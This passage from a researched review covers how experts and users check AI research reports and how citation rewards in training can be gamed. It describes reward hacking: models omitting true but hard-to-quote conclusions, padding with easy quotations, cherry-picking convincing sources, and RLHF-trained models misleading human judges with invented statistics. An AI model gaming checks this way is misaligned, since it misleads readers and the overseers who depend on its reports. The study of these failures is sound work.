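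None of these audits covers everything a reader has to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, concludes that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to the source's reliability.

### How well experts check

Wrong citations would do less harm if readers caught them. The paper that introduced the automated checker *DeepFact* also tested how well human experts find errors in deep research reports.

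The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each expert proposed six research questions on subjects they had published on, then chose the three resulting AI reports they felt most confident checking. The claims they checked included 143 whose answers the researchers already knew. Of these, 23 were sound and 120 contained a planted error, such as a misattributed citation, reversed cause and effect, or a missing qualifier. The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

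Working alone, they judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8 per cent), though they reported high confidence. They caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 seeded errors, depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they judged correctly. They therefore missed between 27 and 47 per cent of the errors, even though the conditions should have made them unusually careful.

The experts had to judge each claim against the wider literature as well as the source it cited. This was harder than the tasks in the timed experiments, where the evidence was usually on the screen. Building the benchmark took over 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds, and few readers of an ordinary report would spend that long on one sentence.

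The researchers then had an AI agent check the same claims. When the agent disagreed with the current verdict, it had to present its evidence, and the expert decided which case was stronger. They repeated this twice with better agents. Accuracy rose to 80.4 per cent after the first round, 85.3 after the second and 90.9 after the third.

The published percentages for the first round imply these counts:

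| Before the expert saw the agent's case | Test claims | Expert right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Expert wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The expert and the agent together did better than either alone. The agent alone was right about 104 of the 143 claims, or 73 per cent. Experts accepted most of the agent's good corrections, and the agent misled them only four times. But when both were wrong, no one corrected the error, so it matters whether an AI checker makes the same mistakes as the reader.

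This result is much better than those of the earlier experiments on explanations, where wrong explanations often persuaded people. The experts knew their subjects, had money at stake and could compare two sets of evidence. They had also reached their own verdicts before seeing the agent's, which may have made them harder to mislead. The study can't show which of these mattered. It also had no group that reviewed the claims again without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

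The later rounds took less work. Experts had to examine all 621 claims in the main test set on the first pass, then 361, 247 and 182 in the three rounds with agents. The first pass took 65.5 per cent of their total time on this set. For an ordinary report, a second agent could likewise dispute specific claims and give evidence, and the reader could start with those disputes. This would save the most time if the reader could skip the first full check, but the experts in this study did not skip it.

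### How often readers open the evidence

People may check less when there is no test or bonus. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analyzed logs of 258,935 queries made between February and August 2025 to two Ai2 tools, one that writes reports (Scholar QA) and one that finds papers. Most of the queries came before Ai2 launched Asta, on 25 August according to Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa.

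Each citation in Scholar QA has a card of excerpts with a link to the paper's page. Readers clicked at least one of these links in only 5.5 per cent of the reports that a language model rated as high quality, and in 3.8 per cent of those it rated as low quality.

These figures probably understate how much people check, because a reader can compare a claim with the excerpt on the card without following the link. The click rate on the inline evidence was 27 per cent higher for users' fourth queries than for their first. Haddad and colleagues take this as a sign that people discover the cards and learn to verify claims with them. That is plausible, but the rate was still low after the rise, and people who return for a fourth query may be more diligent than those who leave.

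It is also unclear why people click on links. They may doubt a claim, or the paper may look interesting. If doubt were the main reason, poor reports should have drawn more clicks, but they drew fewer. The researchers treat clicks as a sign that the tool satisfied the user, since people who clicked were more likely to come back.

The median Scholar QA session lasted eight minutes, including about two minutes of waiting for each report. At 240 words a minute, an average report of 2,400 words takes ten minutes to read, so a typical session is too short to read a whole report, let alone check it. However, half of Scholar QA's users reopened an earlier report, typically after several hours. Users also often read selectively, skipping the introduction 43 per cent of the time and opening sections out of sequence in 52.4 per cent of reports.

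A reader who goes straight to the recommendations won't see qualifications and excerpts placed elsewhere, which is another reason to put them beside the claims they affect.

### Mandatory checkpoints

Some systems make people stop and approve the AI's work. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) presents CoSLR, a tool for systematic literature reviews. AI agents draft the research questions and search terms, analyze the papers and write a report. The researcher must approve the search strategy, choose the papers and validate the final report before exporting it.

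Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, used the tool for about 15 minutes and then rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". On a 5-point scale, 22 gave a 4 or 5, 22 gave a 3, and 19 gave a 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third would accept unchecked text, even though the tool's safety depends on people checking what it writes.

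That may go too far, because the researchers asked about trust and did not observe anyone accepting a report. People may check a summary they trust before publication, or be too busy to check one they distrust. The study's point about checkpoints is more useful. A person can pass one with a single confirmation, so a record of approval shows only that someone clicked a button. The researchers suggest, but did not test, making people open a cited source or compare specific claims with the evidence at the stages where errors matter most.

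### When the reader checks everything

Physicians have a strong reason to check AI drafts, because they remain responsible for what they send to patients. In a pilot study with three physicians, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. An AI model drafted each section, and the editing page showed charts of the patient's data beside the sentences they supported, much like source excerpts.

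The physicians reviewed 24 reports and compared them with their usual method of writing reports by hand, which typically took at least 15 minutes per report. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 meant the same as usual, their average rating across 12 questions was 4.86, and they rated the ease of finding information at 5.08. They changed about 8.3 per cent of the content and found no critical safety problems.

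The drafts did not clearly save time, with a rating of 4.79 for time saved. One physician thought they took more time than writing by hand, and the other two saw little or no difference. The researchers attribute this to an "accountability paradox", in which a physician who is legally responsible for a draft has to verify all of it, however good it is.

This explanation fits Lijo's model, in which people who would lose a lot from a missed error keep checking even when errors are rare. If this explanation is right, labelling doubtful claims would save these physicians little time, because the physicians would check the other claims anyway. Features that make each check faster would help more. The charts were meant to do that, but every draft had them, so the pilot can't show whether checking would have taken longer without them. With only three physicians and 24 reports, the pilot was also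 too small to rule out a modest time saving.

### Ratings, logs and causes

The physicians rated their "time saved" on a questionnaire, and nobody published timings of their work with and without the drafts. The CoSLR figures are weaker still. About three-quarters of participants reported saving at least 25 per cent of the time a literature review usually takes, but none had completed a review with the tool. The lowest option was "under 25 per cent", so nobody could report that the tool saved no time or wasted it. People who trusted unchecked output more also tended to report larger savings (a correlation of 0.30), which suggests that some were expressing a general liking for AI. These answers can't replace the times measured in the laboratory experiments.

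Logs record behavior more accurately, but everyone in them used the same design. Scholar QA's readers may rarely open papers because the excerpts already answer their questions, or because they don't check at all. Removing the excerpts might increase link clicks while making checking slower and less common, in which case a higher click rate would indicate a worse design.

The audits compare products that differ in many ways, so if one agent's citations are more accurate than another's, the reason could be its model, its search engine, the length of its reports or the way it attaches citations. Rao and colleagues' test of a link checker is one of the few that changed a single feature and compared errors before and after, but they measured only dead links, not readers' time or mistakes.

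A company with many users could test whether excerpts help readers check reports. It could show excerpts to a random half of its readers and plain links to the rest, then ask volunteers from both groups to check a report that contains seeded errors. It would need to record how long they took and how many errors they caught, since click counts alone cannot show whether the excerpts helped.

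## Training experiments: does rewarding easy checking harm quality or honesty?

A company can make its reports easier to check by adding excerpts or links, or by training the agent to write differently. The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several reports on the same question, a person or a program scores each one, and training makes reports like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, can include how well the citations support the text. But the model may find ways to raise the score that make the report worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

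Rewarding easy checking could do harm in three ways:

- The agent could drop conclusions that are true but hard to support with a quotation.
- It could choose evidence that a checker will find convincing over evidence that fairly represents what the studies found.
- It could make a report look checked without making it right, for example by putting an accurate quotation beside a claim that the quotation doesn't support.

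### A score that rises as the report gets worse

Suppose a developer scores reports only on the share of claims that have an exact quotation. A report on street lamps makes ten claims, eight of which have quotations from two documents. The ninth is that collisions on the neighbouring county's main roads rose by 30 per cent after dimming. The study behind this claim gives its counts only in a table, so the agent has no sentence to quote. The tenth is an inference that the Ashdale result may not hold for the ring road, because traffic is faster there than on village roads.

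| Version of the report | Claims | Claims with a quotation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Without the inference | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| Without the inference or the contrary study | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Full report plus ten easily quoted facts | 20 | 18 | 90% |

A councillor who checked every quotation in the version that scores 100 per cent would find nothing wrong, even though that version no longer gives any reason to doubt that the council can safely dim the ring road. Padding the report also raises the score, and at 30 seconds a claim, the padding adds five minutes of checking.

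The agent doesn't have to intend this. If some of its sampled reports leave out the contrary study by chance, those reports score higher, and training makes the omission more common.

### WebGPT and GopherCite

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. People compared the answers, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The references made the comparisons easier, because it is easier to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true.

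The researchers warned that this procedure encourages a model to pick references that people will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly reflect the evidence. OpenAI predicted on the project's web page that citing sources would eventually stop being enough to establish accuracy, because a capable enough model would choose its sources this way.

The evidence of cherry-picking was thin at the time. The main sign the researchers found was that WebGPT tended to accept the assumptions in a question, which it could also have picked up from GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, WebGPT gave truthful answers more often than GPT-3. It still sometimes quoted very unreliable sources, and in one answer it claimed that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

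Three months later, a DeepMind system called GopherCite showed that an answer can be supported by its source and still be false. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained it to answer each question with a claim and one exact quotation. Software ensured that the quotation matched the source, and people rated whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. On questions that asked for an explanation, reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that passed both tests from 36.4 to 46.3 per cent. Generating 16 answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest raised it to 66.9 per cent.

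On TruthfulQA, however, people rated 59.3 per cent of GopherCite's answers as supported and plausible, but only 22.2 per cent as truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

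The quotations don't seem to have made the model less truthful when it gave an informative answer. Without quotations, Gopher, the underlying model, gave truthful and informative answers to 21.2 per cent of the questions, almost the same share as GopherCite. Gopher was truthful more often overall (31.0 per cent, compared with 22.4 for GopherCite), but the whole difference came from answers that were truthful without being informative. GopherCite had little opportunity to give such answers because it always had to answer the question.

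Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a quote makes some true answers hard to give. If no web page states that Red Bull can't make people grow wings, a model that has to quote something can't easily give the right answer. Their other example is "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which is true but would take a list of every president's occupations to support. TruthfulQA is full of trick questions, so the gap between support and truth is probably smaller for ordinary research. But research reports often make claims like these, such as that something never happened or that no study has tested it.

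GopherCite could also decline to answer when the reward model gave its best answer a low score. When it attempted only 70 per cent of the questions, more than 80 per cent of its explanations and more than 90 per cent of its short factual answers were supported and plausible. Declining improves the figures by dropping the hard cases, much as the shortened street-lamp report does. But GopherCite's reader sees "I don't know", while the councillor can't tell that anything is missing.

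### Training for a weaker checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on school mathematics problems. Part of the training goal was to make its solutions clear enough for a much smaller model to check.

The first experiment rewarded a model only for correct final answers, not for making its solutions easy to check. The model became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

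The researchers then trained two models in repeated rounds. A large model, the "prover", wrote solutions, and a small one, the "verifier", scored them:

1. The verifier practised on a mixture of right and wrong solutions and learned to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The researchers told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". They rewarded helpful solutions for being correct and convincing to the verifier, and sneaky ones for being wrong and convincing.
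3. The new solutions became practice material for the next round's verifier, which learned to catch the sneaky prover's tricks.

As the rounds went on, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people checked its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those from before training and were correct much more often. But it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

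The reward formula may explain part of the tax. For each problem, the researchers subtracted the average verifier score from the score of each solution. The helpful prover's reward was then

> the adjusted score, if it is above zero and the solution is correct
>
> minus the adjusted score, if it is above zero and the solution is wrong
>
> −1, if the adjusted score is zero or less

Suppose the adjusted scores of four solutions are 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the solutions scoring 2 and −1 are correct. The rewards are 2, −1, −1 and −1. The correct solution that the verifier scored as unconvincing gets the same reward as the two wrong ones, so the model learns to avoid it. A research agent would have a similar incentive to leave out a true conclusion that is hard to support.

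The researchers also tried a reward that gave correctness priority over convincingness, but the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. They did not test the resulting solutions on people.

In another version, the researchers rewarded the prover only for the verifier's approval. The prover learned to write solutions that scored highly with the verifier but were mostly wrong, and the researchers ended each round once fewer than 20 per cent of its answers were correct. Accuracy generally took longer to fall that far in later rounds, and with some of the larger verifiers it eventually stayed above that level for all 8,000 training steps allowed. This is direct evidence that a report could pass a check and still be wrong, at least when a small model does the checking.

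The verifier's strength also mattered. The method worked with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these, and a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to follow.

School mathematics is a favorable case because every problem has a known answer and solutions follow a standard pattern. A report on street lamps has no answer key, so a developer couldn't use the same reward.

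### Training on human approval

When developers have no answer key, they often reward whatever people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this practice on two tasks. In the first, a model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and the researchers rewarded it using reward models that predicted human judgments. In the second, the model wrote programs, and the researchers rewarded those that passed two simple tests, because people tended to check programs in a similar way.

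They then asked 35 experienced readers and ten programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
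|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The trained models defended wrong answers more consistently, sometimes with invented statistics or passages taken out of context. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the outputs became more accurate and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

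The models were small and are now old, and the researchers did not reward citations. A citation reward might discourage invented statistics, since a checker could look for their source, but it would do less to discourage selective quotation.

### Rewards for citations in deep research agents

More recent training results suggest that citations and quality can improve together. Earlier studies gave reason to expect that rewarding citations would make reports less useful. People in the timed experiments found quoted answers less useful than free text, and in the 2023 audit of search engines, answers with better citations tended to get lower usefulness ratings.

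In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model to write long, cited research answers. They first trained it on examples of research by GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for meeting criteria specific to each question, and for correct formatting, effective searching and citations that support the claims. This table shows the model's scores on four benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning.

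| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific literature (the score includes citation quality) | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| Health questions | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| Research questions | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| General research reports | 39.0 | 45.4 |

The largest gain was on the benchmark that counts citations, but the other scores rose too, so the training improved citations without lowering overall quality. The results don't show that the citation reward itself improved quality, because the researchers introduced it together with all the other rewards. It could have lowered the other scores a little, with the rest of the training more than making up for it.

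Shao and colleagues also describe how an agent can game the citation reward by copying retrieved text word for word and leaving the reader to draw the conclusions. To discourage such tricks, a language model compares the agent's answers during training and writes new criteria, including penalties for bad habits it detects.

This method can miss omissions that all the sampled answers share. The software deletes any new criterion on which every sampled answer scores the same, because that criterion can't separate good answers from bad. If every sampled report left out the study of main roads, the software would delete a new criterion requiring that study. It keeps criteria based on a search before training, so the study could still count if that search had found it.

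*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes another reward that takes citations into account. It reports that a model trained with this reward outscored several agents built on proprietary data. The comparison used DeepResearch Bench, where a language model rated reports for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they followed instructions. The result is also encouraging, but the agents differ in more than their rewards.

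The details of a citation reward determine which harms it encourages. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a language model judges whether the text of the cited sources supports each claim. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. An uncited factual statement scores zero for support, but an uncited summary or reasoning step gets full marks.

Under this rule, the full street-lamp report could score 100 per cent. The table in the contrary study supports the ninth claim, even though the table has no sentence to quote, and the inference needs no citation. The shortened report would also score 100 per cent, so the score would give the agent no reason to either delete or keep the claim and the inference. The rule also gives the agent a reason to present unsupported facts as reasoning, if the judge can't tell the difference.

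Other designs target padding. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) presents a reward for AI peer reviewers that penalizes an agent for making more than 3.5 citations per source. A limit like this would catch the padded street-lamp report, which has 18 quotations from two documents, but it would also catch the original, which has eight quotations that are not padding.

### Strict and lenient citation judges

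In most of these systems, a language model decides whether a citation deserves a reward, so its mistakes affect what the trained model learns. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, published in July 2026, compares eight possible judges on 624 citations in one long report. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into about 60 per cent of the report's claims, and a person reviewed all the labels. Only 18.4 per cent of the citations, about 115, supported their claims.

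Cheap judges did about as well as expensive ones. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the differences in overall accuracy on factual support could all have been due to chance. GPT-5-mini, one of the cheapest, was the best at judging whether a source was relevant.

Similar overall scores concealed very different mistakes. These counts for factual support follow from the published scores and error rates.

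| Judge | Overall score (F1) | Good citations rejected, out of 115 | Bad citations accepted, out of 509 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 21 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 54 | 12 |

The researchers conclude that the judges' main problem is being too strict, because they caught at least 86 per cent of even the subtlest planted errors but rejected many good citations. All eight judges were also too strict about relevance. An agent trained by a strict judge might learn to cite less or hedge more, because its good citations often go unrewarded.

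Which mistake matters more depends on how good the agent already is. If 80 of an agent's 100 citations are good, GPT-5.4-mini would reject about 15 good ones and accept about three bad ones, so rejecting good citations is the larger problem. Early in training, when an agent's citations may be mostly bad, accepting bad ones could do more damage. In the test report, 71 of the 165 citations that GPT-5.4-mini approved were bad.

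These effects on training are predictions, because the researchers did not train an agent with any of the judges. Other evidence points more to leniency. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study by Qian and colleagues in which citation judges accepted claims that went beyond the cited passage. A developer would therefore need to measure both kinds of error on the agent's own citations, and again as the agent improves.

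### Scoring omissions and correctness

One remedy is to reward coverage as well as support. Suppose the developer lists five points that a good report on street lamps should cover, including the contrary study and the doubt about the ring road, and averages the percentage covered with the quotation score. The full report scores 80 for quotations and 100 for coverage, an average of 90. The shortened report scores 100 for quotations but covers only three of the five points, so its average is 80, and removing the two claims now lowers the reward.

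Rewarding correctness has the best experimental support of the remedies. It worked in the mathematics experiment when combined with the reward for convincing the verifier, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment it greatly reduced the number of convincing wrong answers. *MCite-RL* (2026) applies the same idea to questions about visual documents, rewarding both the accuracy of the answer and how precisely the citation marks the right part of the page. But all of these rewards require questions with known answers.

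Shao and colleagues' lists of criteria are the nearest equivalent for open research questions. They reward content as well as citations, and the reports improved, but the published scores don't isolate their effect on omissions. Whoever writes a list must also know about a contrary study to reward reports for mentioning it. Developers could test the effect on omissions directly by adding a known contrary study to a fixed collection of documents and rewarding reports that mention it.

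Both early teams suggested debate as another way to expose missing evidence, with one model arguing for a claim and another searching for evidence against it. Kirchner and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier debate experiments. In one, debate did not help people who were short of time, while in another, models trained to be persuasive helped non-experts judge answers. Most of these experiments used questions about stories, where the relevant evidence was in a single text.

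### Auditing a random sample

A developer can't afford to have experts check every report during training, but could have them check a few in depth. Suppose 5 per cent of an agent's reports leave out an important study. An auditor who checks 60 randomly chosen reports, and recognizes every such omission, has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

A quick audit would be much weaker. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be misled like anyone else. After training with the task-specific reward model, readers given three minutes rejected only about 35 per cent of the wrong answers. If the auditor noticed omissions at that rate, the chance of finding at least one across 60 reports would fall to about 65 per cent. The auditor therefore needs enough time to search for missing studies as well as to follow the citations.

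Audits could also change what the agent learns, but only with severe penalties. In the street-lamp example, removing the two claims raises the quotation score by 20 points. If auditors check one report in 20 and always notice the omission, the penalty must exceed 400 points (20 ÷ 0.05) for removing the claims to lower the agent's average score.

Researchers already use trusted labels to check automated judges. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) measures how much judges disagree about whether cited sources support claims, and ties its scores to trusted labels instead of looking for a better judge. The paper tests ways of measuring citations. Using deep audits during training to make an agent more honest is still a proposal, which the paper doesn't test.

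### Keeping the checking layer separate

The legibility tax may be partly avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggest training one model to find the answer by whatever reasoning works best, and a second to turn that reasoning into a solution that people can follow. The first model could then solve the problem without having to be clear. They did not test this approach, and they note that their figures may overstate the tax.

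One model could write a research report's prose while a separate system attached quotations, excerpts and labels. Developers could then reward the second system for finding the right passages without rewarding the first for dropping conclusions that are hard to quote. The clinical test of exact quotations indirectly supports part of this idea. Searching again for better evidence after Claude Opus 5 had written its claims more than doubled the share that were fully supported. However, this was a software change and involved no training.

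Separation could make matters worse if the second system were rewarded for making every claim look supported. It might then learn to justify mistakes with one-sided explanations like those that led people to accept wrong answers. To avoid this, it would also have to be rewarded for correctly reporting that it found no support for a claim, or found evidence against it. The report could then keep the doubt about the ring road, labeled "inference, no direct source", and show the contrary study beside it with a link to the table.
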